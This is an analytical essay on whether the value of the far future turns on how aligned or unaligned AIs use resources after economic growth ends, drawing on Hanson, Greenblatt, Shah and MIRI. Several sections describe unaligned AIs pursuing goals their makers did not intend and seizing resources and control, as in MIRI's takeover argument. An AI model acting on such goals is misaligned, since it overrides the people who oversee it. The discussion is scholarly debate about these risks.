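# Whether the value of the far future depends mostly on how aligned or unaligned AIs use resources after economic growth stops

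## The question, and why growth must end

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day control most of the matter and energy that civilisation can reach. Writers on the ethics of the far future disagree about how much it would then matter whether the AIs in control share human values, and the disagreement depends largely on timing. Economic growth cannot go on forever. While it lasts, the owners of resources have reason to use much of what they have to get more, but that reason disappears when growth ends. One view is that the moral value of the far future depends mostly on what the owners do with their resources after growth stops, and so on what they want. A rival view is that most of what ever happens will be part of the effort to grow, and that competition makes this effort efficient and much the same whatever the AIs value. Others agree that the final use of resources matters most, but doubt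 that AIs with human values would use them any better than AIs without.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, predicted in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that people with obedient AIs will use them mainly to raise their own consumption. In a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, a commenter asked him what such consumption would look like a million years from now. The commenter granted that economic forces select for agents that are good at accumulating resources, but thought they probably leave those agents a good deal of freedom once the "cosmic/technological gold rush" is over. The commenter's alternative was that wars and races during the rush waste so much that little remains to consume. Barnett thought such waste unlikely, since competition in the past may well have raised total consumption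 by spurring innovation. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition with "locust-like" ones.

Asking what happens after economic growth stops assumes that it will stop. That assumption needs an argument, because people have predicted limits to growth before and been wrong.

### Why growth has limits

The usual argument that growth must end comes from the economist Robin Hanson. *Limits to Growth* (Hanson 2009) starts with a world economy that doubles roughly every fifteen years. Over ten thousand years it would double about 667 times, growing by a factor of about 10^200. There are roughly 10^57 atoms in the solar system and 10^70 in our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light-years. If our descendants owned the whole galaxy, each atom would have to support an economy 10^130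 times the size of today's. Today's economy has about ten billion people, so each atom would have to support 10^140 people at the present standard of living, one person 10^140 times as well off, or some mixture of the two.

Growth at the current rate would hit physical limits long before the ten thousand years are up. Magnus Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, points out that after about three thousand years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's standard of living, and in that time nobody can reach more than a small part of the galaxy. Slower growth doesn't help much. An economy that doubled only once a century would still grow by a factor of 10^3010 in a million years. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes a passage from *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a future economy of emulated brains.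 In it he gives nearly the same figure, 10^3000, for a million years at the growth rates of the last century. That looks like a slip that understates his case, since a doubling every fifteen years would give something like 10^20,000.

An obvious reply is that economics is about value, not matter. Bryan Caplan, another economist, made it in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009). He imagined a universe containing only one person and a virtual-reality machine so good that the person is a god inside it, and asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. Hanson responded by asking what people would give up for such a life. Suppose someone lives at bare subsistence and their satisfaction rises with the square root of income. A certain twentyfold raise, which would bring them to today's world average, would multiply their satisfaction by about 4.5. A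 living standard 10^140 times higher would multiply it by 10^70. This person should therefore turn down the certain raise for a roll of 69 ten-sided dice that grants the higher standard only if every die shows a one, because a 10^-69 chance of multiplying satisfaction by 10^70 still multiplies expected satisfaction by 10. Hanson allowed that being emperor of a simulated universe would be fun, but he knew of no experience that anyone would want on those terms.

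This answer depends on how human beings value things, and Hanson concedes in his post that someone could perhaps design creatures capable of greater heights. That concession matters in a future run by AIs. But limits on computation and energy apply to minds of any kind, and they fill most of this gap in the argument. Vinding collects several of these limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most that a one-kilogram computer could do under the laws of physics, and found it some forty orders of magnitude beyond existing machines. If computing power doubles every two years, it will reach that limit in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman assumed that a civilisation could colonise space at the speed of light and still concluded that the doubling could not continue for more than 600 years. For energy, Tom Murphy assumed growth of 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold per century.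 At that rate, civilisation would need the whole output of the Sun in about 1,350 years and that of every star in the galaxy in about 2,500. Fusion would not remove the limit, because after 1,400 years of such growth any power source would have to produce more power than the Sun.

These ceilings apply to any mind that must compute to enjoy anything. Escaping them would require a mind whose well-being rises without limit on a fixed amount of computation. Physics does not strictly rule that out, because it does not measure well-being, but it is a strange assumption to rely on.

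Vinding reports that Caspar Oesterheld raised a doubt about these limits, since earlier predictions of a limit had also seemed solid and then failed. Those predictions mostly concerned food and raw materials, and people got around them with new inventions. Getting around the present limits would require a usable new source of energy (such as dark energy), faster-than-light travel, or making new universes and drawing on their resources. Vinding thinks these unlikely but does not rule them out, and he adds that the true limits may instead be far tighter than the theoretical ones. Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that even a connection to a new universe would probably do little for the resources left in this one. It seems fair to treat the end of growth as well established, provided that physics is roughly as we know it.

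### Innovation and expansion stop at different times

An economy can grow by learning to do more with the resources it has or by acquiring more resources. Hanson's argument covers both kinds of growth, but they might not stop at the same time, and the length of the gap matters a good deal for what comes later.

Innovation stops when there is little left worth discovering about how to arrange atoms. In a passage that Business Insider quotes, Hanson expects useful discoveries to come astronomically more slowly, even though an effectively infinite number of possible designs would remain to search. He expects the same, perhaps somewhat later, of designs for social, artistic or entertainment purposes.

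Growth could end soon. Hanson has projected from past accelerations that the world economy may shift, within about seventy years, to doubling every week or two. By Vinding's calculation, ten thousand years of growth at today's pace would then take less than a century, so growth would reach its limits within a century or two. The shift is speculative, and Vinding also takes seriously the possibility that growth rates have already peaked. If the shift does come, useful discovery would be more or less finished while almost all of the galaxy lay untouched, because nothing sent from Earth can travel more than a hundred light-years in a century, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

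Expansion would continue after that, but growth would keep slowing. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at a steady speed fills a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. After *t* years of spreading, its resources therefore grow at a rate of 3/*t* per year. That is 0.3 per cent a year after a thousand years and 0.0003 per cent after a million, by which time the next doubling takes some 260,000 years. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), a blog reply to Hanson, makes the general point that spreading beyond the solar system adds resources only polynomially (as a fixed power of time), which cannot keep up with exponential growth. The growth rate falls sharply early on, but the amount added each year keeps rising. A frontier that moves outward for a billion years takes in vastly more matter in its last million years than in its first.

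Physical limits eventually stop the frontier. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on life under superintelligent AI, names available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe as the only constraints in the long run. The acceleration carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of any ship, so the resources a civilisation can claim are finite even if it never meets another.

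### Terms

The *growth phase* is the period in which knowledge, output or controlled resources are still increasing substantially. No particular annual rate marks its end, because even 0.0003 per cent a year is substantial if the civilisation has yet to acquire most of what it will ever own. *Stasis* is the period after growth has stopped because civilisation has reached physical and technical limits. People or AIs in stasis may still live, make art, quarrel and run enormous computations for trillions of years. Both terms can apply to a region as well as to the whole civilisation. A star system far behind the frontier is in stasis if its inhabitants have nothing left to learn and no unclaimed systems nearby, even if the civilisation is still expanding elsewhere.

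*Instrumental activity* is work, such as research, construction, defence or expansion, that someone does to gain or produce something else. *Consumption* is the use of resources for whatever their owners want for its own sake, and *post-growth consumption* is consumption during stasis. Both instrumental activity and consumption can occur during growth and during stasis. Workers in a growing economy take holidays, and someone may have to stand guard or repair machines long after growth ends.

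"Aligned" is the most troublesome of these terms. Some people mean that an AI does what its owners or users want, and others mean that it does what is good. Barnett argues that the big AI laboratories have settled on something close to the first meaning, but add that the AI should also respect moral norms and avoid harmful output. One commenter on his post preferred a broader use, to remind developers that their duties go beyond obedience, but admitted to having lost that argument. In this report, an *aligned AI* pursues what the humans it answers to want, even if that is not morally best. An *unaligned AI* pursues goals of its own that its makers did not intend. An AI that faithfully serves a cruel owner is therefore aligned, and an unaligned AI might do a great deal of good. Defining alignment as moral goodness would make an aligned future better by definition, when people disagree about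 whether it is better and by how much.

### Share of the total and share of the difference

Most of the debate assumes total utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being, with every being's well-being counted equally whenever and wherever it lives. An extra good life then makes the world better, and a period with vastly more good lives in it counts for vastly more. (Other moral views weigh the two phases differently.)

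On this assumption one can write the total value of a future as

V = G + S

where G is the value that arises in the growth phase and S the value that arises in stasis. Either may be negative, if suffering outweighs happiness. Now compare a future under aligned AIs (a) with one under unaligned AIs (u). The gap between them is

D = (Ga − Gu) + (Sa − Su)

The numbers below are invented, purely as an illustration.

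| | Aligned future | Unaligned future | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth phase (G) | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Stasis (S) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total (V) | 100 | 91 | 9 |

The growth phase holds 90 per cent of the value in the aligned future and about 99 per cent in the unaligned one, but the whole difference in value between the two futures arises in stasis. The claim that one phase "dominates" can therefore mean either that it contains most of the value or that it contains most of the difference between an aligned and an unaligned future, and one of these can be true when the other is false.

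This matters for both sides of the dispute. Suppose nearly all the minds that ever exist work during the growth phase, and competition makes their lives much the same whatever the AIs value. Then G would be large and Ga and Gu nearly equal, but this would not show that alignment makes no difference, because Sa and Su could still be far apart. Similarly, showing that stasis holds nearly all the value would not show that alignment matters. If G is 10 and S is 90 in both futures, stasis holds nine-tenths of the value but D is zero. This is roughly the situation if unaligned AIs' consumption would be as valuable as that of aligned AIs.

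The two terms of D can also have opposite signs. If unaligned AIs did better by 4 in the growth phase and worse by 9 in stasis, D would be 5, and stasis's share of it would be 180 per cent. In such cases it is better to compare the sizes of the two terms than to use percentages.

D is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to work on alignment. If the work shifts one percentage point of probability from the unaligned future to the aligned one, its expected gain is a hundredth of D, or 0.09 units using the table's figures. The 90 units from the growth phase don't affect this gain because both futures include them. They do matter when alignment is compared with another cause, such as preventing a disaster that would leave no civilisation of any kind. If the aligned future would otherwise follow, such a disaster would forfeit all 100 of its units, so reducing the chance of disaster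 by one percentage point would gain a full unit, about eleven times as much as the alignment work.

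## The case that consumption after growth decides the value of the future

According to this view, nearly all of the gap in value between an aligned and an unaligned future arises in stasis. The argument has four premises:

1. Most resources remain when growth ends.
2. Their owners are then free to use them as they like.
3. Computation yields far more value when someone uses it to create value than when value is a side effect of production.
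4. Aligned AIs would serve some owners who aim at the good, while unaligned AIs probably would not aim at it.

If so many resources remain when growth stops, and creating value deliberately is so much more productive, then the value created during growth is small compared with what could be created afterward. Whether the aligned and unaligned futures differ after growth stops depends on whose aims the AIs serve.

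The main source for this argument is a set of comments that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2024 under a post by Barnett. Barnett had argued that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer aligned AIs to unaligned ones. Greenblatt replied that Barnett had missed the main consideration, which is how much value people or AIs will deliberately create. He did not try to prove in these comments that total utilitarians should prefer aligned AIs. He called the comments quick and somewhat messy notes, and warned that working in AI safety might bias him.

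### Counting the future by its resources

Writers in this debate usually measure a future by the good lives its resources could support, an approach they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Astronomical Waste* that very advanced technology could sustain a very large population of happy people in the part of the universe we can reach. Every year of delay in developing that technology and settling that region therefore loses a great many good lives. Even so, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should focus on making technology safer rather than speeding it up, because the chance that colonisation ever happens matters far more than its date. He thought a modified version of this conclusion holds even for utilitarians with a "person-affecting" view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody.

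Greenblatt estimates that getting advanced AI a year earlier would gain about one part in ten billion of the resources that civilisation could ever use. At that rate, raising the probability of getting those resources at all by one percentage point is worth as much as getting advanced AI a hundred million years sooner.

Colonisation alone is not quite the right goal, though, since an unaligned AI might colonise everything within reach and fill it with something worthless. *Astronomical waste*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, notes that authors now typically use the phrase to mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion rather than the cost of delay, and this meaning covers such a case.

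Forethought's *Better Futures* uses illustrative numbers to compare ensuring that civilisation survives with improving how it uses its future. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, supposes that civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and that a surviving civilisation achieves 10 per cent of the value it could. Removing every threat to survival would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but the future would still achieve only 10 per cent of its potential, so the expected gain would be 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. The example shows how much can depend on the way a civilisation uses its future, even when survival is likely. However, the result depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent, and the calculation does not show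 that aligned AI would supply the missing 90 per cent.

### Most resources remain, and their owners can choose

Most resources would be left for consumption if useful invention ended long before expansion did, because a civilisation would then acquire almost all of its matter and energy with little research left to do. The owner of a newly claimed star system may need some of its resources to launch the next ships and guard against neighbours, but the rest have no obvious productive use. There is also little pressure to use them quickly. If a year's delay means losing one part in ten billion, a delay of a million years means losing about a hundredth of one per cent.

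Greenblatt expects that only a tiny fraction of available computation will go towards economic production. He gave no calculation for this, called it something between a consideration and a claim, and thought it might be his biggest disagreement with Barnett. Others partly support his view. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, has argued that colonisers who plan to spend their resources on happiness later lose little in the race to claim them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, expects spacefaring civilisations to trade rather than fight, because they will have reached the same limits of technology when they meet and would gain less from a long war than from a bargain. Holders of the view worry about one exception, a race so wasteful that it uses up the shared resources.

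The premise about freedom comes from a "gold rush" comment under Barnett's 2023 post by Wei Dai, a programmer who also writes on philosophy and AI. Selection for accumulating resources acts only on what agents do while there are still resources to gain. Someone who wants a galaxy full of happy people and someone who wants a galaxy full of paperclips have the same reason to invest first and spend later, so competition favors neither until they start spending, when it is mostly over.

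This leaves an owner free to do good but gives no reason to expect that they will. Dai was less worried about selfishness than about moral, philosophical and strategic mistakes, and he counted wars and arms races as strategic mistakes. Barnett did not dispute that owners would have this freedom, but he expected the ordinary preferences of consumers, who mostly have no interest in revising them through philosophy, to shape the future more than anyone's considered ideals.

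### Purpose and side effects

A factory that runs on conscious AIs may produce some happiness without anyone intending it. Greenblatt gives three reasons why this would add up to little: production uses a small part of all computation, only some of that part involves anything that matters morally, and the part that does matter yields much less value per unit of computation than minds designed to have good lives. These reductions multiply, so none has to be extreme. If each were a factor of ten, side effects would contribute a thousandth of the value that the same civilisation could create by deliberately using all its computation for that purpose.

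The case depends mostly on value density. The general argument is that powerful optimisers get what they aim at and seldom get much of anything else. An economy selects working minds for the cost and quality of their work, so the best design for a job would have a wonderful life only by luck. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses aeroplanes to illustrate how optimisers get what they aim at. Very few ways of shaping metal make a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were trying to build them. Forethought likewise thinks that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value, but that this is no reason to despair if enough people are aiming at one of them.

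Greenblatt also expects side effects to matter less as technology improves. Factory farming is the obvious counterexample, since it causes vast suffering that hardly anyone wants. He replies that the suffering comes from a primitive method of making meat, and that at the limit of technology the cheapest method would very likely involve no animals that can suffer. This is plausible for meat, because the animal's mind contributes nothing to the product. It is less clear for work that takes intelligence, because that work needs a mind, and nobody knows whether the cheapest mind that could do it would feel anything. How large a difference in density the argument needs depends on how much computation is used for work.

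Barnett objected that the contrast undervalues consumption. He argued that economic consumption satisfies preferences, including the preference to be happy, and that for a utilitarian, an AI that selfishly gives itself an intensely good experience does as much good as one that gives the same experience to another. The disagreement was partly a misunderstanding. Greenblatt had used "side effects" to mean the lives of AIs at work, and he had read Barnett as saying that most value would come from those lives. Barnett replied that he had worded the passage poorly and had meant only to explain how AIs would come to be conscious.

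Disagreement remained about selfish consumption. Greenblatt argued that it would produce far less happiness than the resources allow because it involves too few people. If each of the roughly 10^10 humans spent a share of the galaxies on personal satisfaction without creating anyone new, a tiny population would live in immense luxury. Someone trying to create as much happiness as possible would use the same resources for vastly more minds. This argument is strong for humans who keep their numbers down but weaker for AIs, which might copy themselves freely, and Greenblatt conceded that their case is less clear. He guessed that present training methods give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences.

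If deliberate aims matter this much, differences between aims matter too. Greenblatt guesses that two agents could both maximise "good experiences" as each understands them, yet differ a hundredfold or more in how much good, by his standards, they produce per unit of computation. If he is right, an unaligned AI that cared about some sort of happiness could still waste 99 per cent of the good its resources could have produced.

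### Whose aims the resources would serve

Nobody in this exchange assumes that humans would devote the cosmos to doing good. Greenblatt uses billionaires as a rough guide and suggests that they give something like 10 per cent of their income to altruistic causes. He expects the share to rise, because some humans will eventually reflect on their values and become far more intelligent, or at least take advice from minds that are. He thinks human preferences will change far more in the next ten million years than they did in the last two thousand. Owners who want computation might also buy it cheaply from owners who care more about status.

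He adds that human selfishness doesn't much help Barnett's argument, because unaligned AIs may be selfish too. The comparison therefore depends on what each side does with the resources it spends altruistically. Suppose that humans with aligned AIs spend a tenth of all resources on exactly what Greenblatt would judge best after long reflection, and that the rest produces no value. Suppose also that unaligned AIs are perfectly altruistic by their own standards and spend everything on good experiences of the kind they prefer, which produce a hundredth as much value per unit of resources. The aligned future then gets 10 per cent of the possible value and the unaligned one gets 1 per cent.

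The example assumes that human altruists, after reflection, would agree with Greenblatt about what is best. If their views also turned out a hundred times worse by his standards, the aligned future would get a tenth of 1 per cent and would lose the comparison. So the argument depends on human convergence. Greenblatt expects "substantial convergence among morally thoughtful humans" towards views like his own. He expects notably less between himself and AIs, because he thinks current training will leave AIs with messy, complicated and specific values. He acknowledges that he is only summarising arguments he did not give, and he lists the degree of human convergence among the questions that need answering.

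Forethought doubts that present agreement is good evidence that people's values will converge. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts rather than values. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences for society. But Forethought thinks this gives reason to expect only very limited kinds of convergence. That seems right, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. People who agree about them today could still disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy when everyone is healthy and rich.

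The argument does not require a preference for the human species. Greenblatt compares three societies that might inherit the future. The first consists of humans much like us. The second consists of humans with a genetic quirk that makes them care unchangeably, and for its own sake, only about the number of paperclips in existence. The third consists of aliens who are utterly unlike us in most ways but have something like our concepts of morality, pain, pleasure and altruism, and are about as altruistic as we are. Greenblatt would be almost equally happy with the ordinary humans and the aliens, and quite unhappy with the humans who care only about paperclips. He would prefer the aliens if they were considerably more altruistic than us. On this view, an AI's origins matter only as evidence about what its values will be.

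### Shah's toy model

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI alignment, made a simpler argument in the same discussion. Since we know that some humans are total utilitarians but do not know what unaligned AIs would value, he thought it would be odd if utilitarian values fared better under the AIs. In his toy model, he grants Barnett's claim that AIs will share humanity's high-level moral concepts and works out what follows.

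Suppose a million value systems are compatible with those concepts, and one of them is yours. Humanity's values are a set of a thousand drawn from the million, and yours is in the set because you are human. If aligned AIs weight all thousand equally, your values get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI's values are another set, of some size S, drawn at random from the same million. The chance that your values are in it is S/1,000,000. If they are, their weight is 1/S. The expected weight is therefore

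(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

and the size of the set cancels out. By your lights the aligned future looks a thousand times better. The same holds if you replace "your values" with "utilitarianism".

Shah assumed uniform sampling and equal weights for simplicity, and both assumptions could be wrong. Some value systems may be much more likely than others to emerge in any intelligent mind, and the powerful may have disproportionate influence. Barnett thinks that creating many good experiences is a simple enough goal for AIs to arrive at independently. Shah agreed that his model did not capture his own view of how much the rise of utilitarianism depended on chance. He still thought utilitarianism was less likely to arise in AIs than in humans, since he suspected that human utilitarians hold their views partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy.

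The model also assumes that resources governed by anyone else's values are worth nothing to you, and this assumption affects the result more than either of the other two. Let *q* be the average worth to you of resources that serve some other value system, on a scale where your own ideal use is worth 1. The aligned future is then worth 1/1,000 + (999/1,000)*q*, and the formula for the unaligned future is similar.

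| Worth of other value systems (*q*) | Aligned | Unaligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Shah's model) | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.5000 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 for human values, 0.01 for AI values | 0.101 | 0.010 | 10 |

If other value systems are a hundredth as good as your own, as Greenblatt suggested, the aligned future is only about 10 per cent better. The ratio reaches a thousand only if they are far worse than that. In the last row, almost the whole gap comes from other humans' values being closer to yours than an AI's are, and the chance that your exact values survive adds very little.

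Shah's replies to Barnett rely on this kind of resemblance. Barnett asked whether the argument would also condemn ordinary generational change, since we don't know whether the next generation's values will serve utilitarian ends better than ours do. One could reply that the next generation will at least be human, but that seems to assume moral values are innate, a claim Barnett considered largely without evidence. One could also appeal to the long record of human generations, but that record shouldn't reassure a utilitarian, because utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force five hundred or a thousand years ago. Barnett suggested that anyone who fears drift this much should try to keep the present generation alive.

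Shah partly agreed. He would think it very bad if future people came to believe that the only glory is in war and had the power to act on that belief across the reachable universe. But he expected his values to correlate more closely with those of future humans than with those of unaligned AIs, because he shares more background with the humans. This could be true even if the values aren't innate, since some may be useful in many human cultures but useless in a culture of AIs. He also thought that people may soon be able to set their values more deliberately, and that anyone who worries that values will drift would do better to spread their own than to extend the lives of people who now hold them.

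Barnett extended the argument to other changes, such as the arrival of genetically engineered humans, uploaded minds, or conscious aliens of human ability who come through a portal. These beings would be less like us than our grandchildren will be, yet an impartial utilitarian might not regret any of these changes. If utilitarian values are robust enough to survive them, they might also survive in AIs, and if the values are fragile, future humans will probably lose them too. Shah said that engineered and uploaded humans seemed broadly fine to him because he does not think such values are fragile. He also said that the aliens would worry him less than superintelligent AIs with unknown goals.

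Barnett's dilemma works only if values are equally fragile under every kind of change, but they could easily survive a change of body and not a change in the process that formed them. The exchange does show that unfamiliarity alone is a poor argument against AIs, so the case for alignment needs evidence about what training produces.

Neither of them pointed out that in the toy model, with *q* at zero, even the aligned future realises only a thousandth of the value you think possible. Greenblatt did say that if Barnett were right that humans and unaligned AIs both neglect moral value, he would be excited about persuading humanity to hand most of its resources to a carefully built AI successor, with moral views that people could accept as reasonable without knowing their own place in society.

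### MIRI's version

Researchers at MIRI hold a much starker form of the view, in which unaligned AIs would create almost nothing of value. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that superintelligent AIs will pursue goals persistently, and that nearly any goal gives them reason to acquire as many resources and as much control as they can. It also argues that training may produce the wrong goals, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but the humans it produced want sweet and fatty food, which tracked fitness only until people invented junk food. Training may likewise leave an AI pursuing a stand-in for what its makers rewarded. MIRI warns that our inability to predict the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as having two possible results doesn't give a lottery ticket a 50% chance of winning.

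That argument mainly concerns human survival. The fullest statement on the value of what comes afterwards is a 2022 essay by Soares. He ranks four futures, with a large drop in value at each step: humans helped by friendly superintelligence, humans who never build it, a randomly chosen alien species, and misaligned AI. He is optimistic about human aims, and by his off-the-cuff odds, humans who never build superintelligence and never meet anyone stronger have about an 82 per cent chance of a future at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations.

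Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because they would have evolved, as we did, so their goals are more likely to overlap with ours. He also doubts that misaligned AIs would be conscious. He argues that great power over the world does not require conscious experience, and gives the example of an imaginary time machine that takes random actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. The machine would steer the world to a very unlikely state without thinking. Soares suspects that human consciousness came from accidents of evolution that training would probably not repeat. He gave about a 90 per cent chance that, among hundreds of independently built superintelligences, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He said that he had not refined his figures much, and he did not explain the theory of consciousness behind them.

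*Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to Soares and MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a future they fear. Ten thousand years from now, every star within ten thousand light years has a shell around it that harvests its energy, and nobody is happy about it. Elsewhere in the supplement, they add that even a sentient superintelligence would be unlikely to want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

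If this is right, Su is close to zero and the whole value of the aligned future's stasis is at stake. But the conclusion doesn't follow just because most possible goals are worthless, since training does not pick goals at random. MIRI's comparison with evolution suggests that an AI's goals will differ from what its makers intended, but it does not show that those goals will have nothing to do with happiness. The human case fits that stronger claim poorly, because evolution gave us whatever concern we have for strangers as well as a taste for junk food.

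## The case that the effort of growing is most of what happens

People who think that consumption after growth decides the value of the future treat growth mainly as a way to get resources. But growing takes work, and somebody has to do it. If the work of settling billions of galaxies occupies most of the minds that will ever exist, then most of what ever happens to anyone will happen during the growth phase. One can build an argument on this thought:

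1. Competition punishes anyone who diverts resources from growth.
2. Aligned and unaligned AIs therefore act much alike while they grow.
3. Growth takes up most of the resources, minds or events that there will ever be.
4. The minds that do the work matter morally.
5. Most of the value of the long-run future is therefore common to the aligned and unaligned futures.

Nobody seems to have published this whole argument, and the version here draws on several works, mostly by Robin Hanson, who wrote them for other purposes. His models of space colonisation support the claim about competition and bear on how much of the available resources growth uses up. He does not conclude from them that most of the value comes from growth, or that alignment makes little difference.

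### Why competition might make everyone race

The pressure to put everything into growth could start on Earth. In his blog post *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson expects wages to return eventually to subsistence, once technology lets the working population grow faster than wealth. AIs can multiply very fast, so when they can do nearly all human work, wages should fall to what it costs to run an AI. Workers earning that little have nothing to spare for luxuries, whatever they value. But the surplus goes to the owners of the machines, so everyone will put everything into growth only if competition forces the owners to do so too.

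Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* argues that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce will end up as a small minority. Hanson (2003) made a stronger claim on a mailing list, in reply to Robert Bradbury's proposal that advanced life naturally comes to prefer staying hidden and not spreading. He wrote that unless something gains unified control over the universe, evolution will rule in the long run and favour whatever preferences produce the most descendants.

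Hanson (1998) had already modelled this idea mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He wanted to use economic theory in place of astronomers' guesses about alien societies, such as Carl Sagan and William Newman's argument that only peaceful civilisations would last long enough to colonise the galaxy.

In the model, space is mostly empty, and the useful resources lie at scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Technology has stopped improving. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. Colonists vary in what they value, and each colony acts on its own. The wave of colonisation has been spreading long enough for the fastest colonists to have pulled ahead.

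Suppose a colony grows for a time *s* and by then has resources R(*s*) to spend on seeds. Each seed costs C, and faster or tougher seeds cost more. Dust and breakdowns destroy many on the way, so that a colony must launch A seeds to expect one survivor. The number of seeds it delivers to the next generation is then

G = R(*s*) / (C × A)

Colonists choose how long to grow, how fast and tough to make their seeds, and how far to send them. The front of the wave moves at the highest average speed that still keeps G at 1 or more.

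At the front, G must be exactly 1. Whether a colony there launches a hundred seeds or a trillion, on average only one founds a new colony. If G were 2, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until colonies at the front had no surplus survivors left to give up for speed.

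The same process eliminates consumption at the front. Suppose one lineage keeps a tenth of its resources for its own enjoyment and tries to match the others' speed. Its G is 0.9, so it shrinks by a tenth every generation, and after a hundred generations it has about one colony left for every 38,000 it began with. It can keep up its numbers only by going more slowly, and then it falls behind.

Hanson also calculated how many resources these colonists would use to gain small advantages. Suppose seeds face a constant risk per light year and only one in a trillion survives the trip. Halving the risk per light year raises survival to one in a million, so a colonist would put up to a million times as many resources into each of the tougher seeds. Travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light rather than 99 takes about 3.5 times as much energy, and gets a ship to a star a hundred light years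 away only eleven months sooner. If the first to land takes everything, that lead could justify the extra energy.

Aligned and unaligned AIs might both choose to race, each for its own reasons, as Wei Dai's "gold rush" comment supposed. Or those that refuse to race might disappear from the front. The difference matters because an AI that races by choice still has its original aims when the race ends, while selection over many generations may eliminate every aim except speed. Hanson's approach covers both cases, since it could work if colonists inherit stable habits for selection to act on, or if a few of them set out to win at any cost.

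Hanson has another reason to expect AIs to resemble us, which does not depend on competition. In *Beware Othering AIs* (2026), he says that people are giving AIs human culture, much as they give it to their children. If that makes AIs like us, it should do so after growth stops as well as during it. This is therefore a reason to think that unaligned AIs would consume much as we would, whether or not growth is most of what happens.

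### What the race leaves behind

Most colonists in the 1998 model eventually fall behind the front through bad luck. Hanson was especially interested in them because most of the colonised volume lies far behind the front. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they continue to chase the front. Each generation stays longer at each oasis than the last and finds more of the good sites taken, but they will tolerate only so slow a rate of growth. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

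He thought this might explain why we see no sign of aliens. Astronomers surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars and found that less than 1 per cent of each star's light was striking anything close by. That seems odd if a colonising civilisation uses whatever it can reach. But building a structure to collect most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to be worthwhile for colonists in a hurry, so they could have passed through long ago and left nearly everything unused.

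The first colonists would leave most resources unused, which is a problem for the claim that growth takes up most of them. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a colony that leaves after ten thousand can use at most a millionth of its light. Growth might still account for most of what happens, but only if nobody uses the rest. Hanson thought that slower colonists with different preferences might follow the first wave and take what it ignored. A second wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would still reach about half the volume. He said that leaving out such waves was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

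Hanson (2008) returned to the question of who stays behind in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a chapter about the lives of our descendants a million years from now. "Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries. He again assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nobody can travel faster than light. He adds that colonists gain little by developing neighbouring oases together, that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one voyage, and that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than it yields, though long-range weapons might still destroy one.

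Life at the front is much like that in the earlier model. Colonies grow as fast as they can, without regard for what happens to the oasis afterwards, and devote few resources to anything that doesn't speed them up. Hanson compares this to the lives of most wild plants and animals, and of most people in history, who lived at subsistence. He thinks the colonists could still find value and happiness in such lives. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants, and says he is neither praising this future nor warning against it.

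In "Staying Behind", he considers when a colony would stop racing. If every colony put everything into the race, a visitor far behind the front would find mostly wrecked seeds and abandoned settlements. But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources at oases that are already far behind. For example, a launch may leave a little of a colony's capital unused, and the colonists who remain can then give up on the front and develop what is left. Even if this happened at only a few oases, they could send seeds to their deserted neighbours, and almost every oasis in the region would soon be well developed.

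Since invasion isn't worthwhile, whoever settles an oasis first can hold it indefinitely. The character of the region therefore depends for a long time on what the first colonists to pass through were inclined to leave behind. Competition selects only weakly against leaving anyone behind, and Hanson concludes that the habits of those who stay could be somewhat arbitrary.

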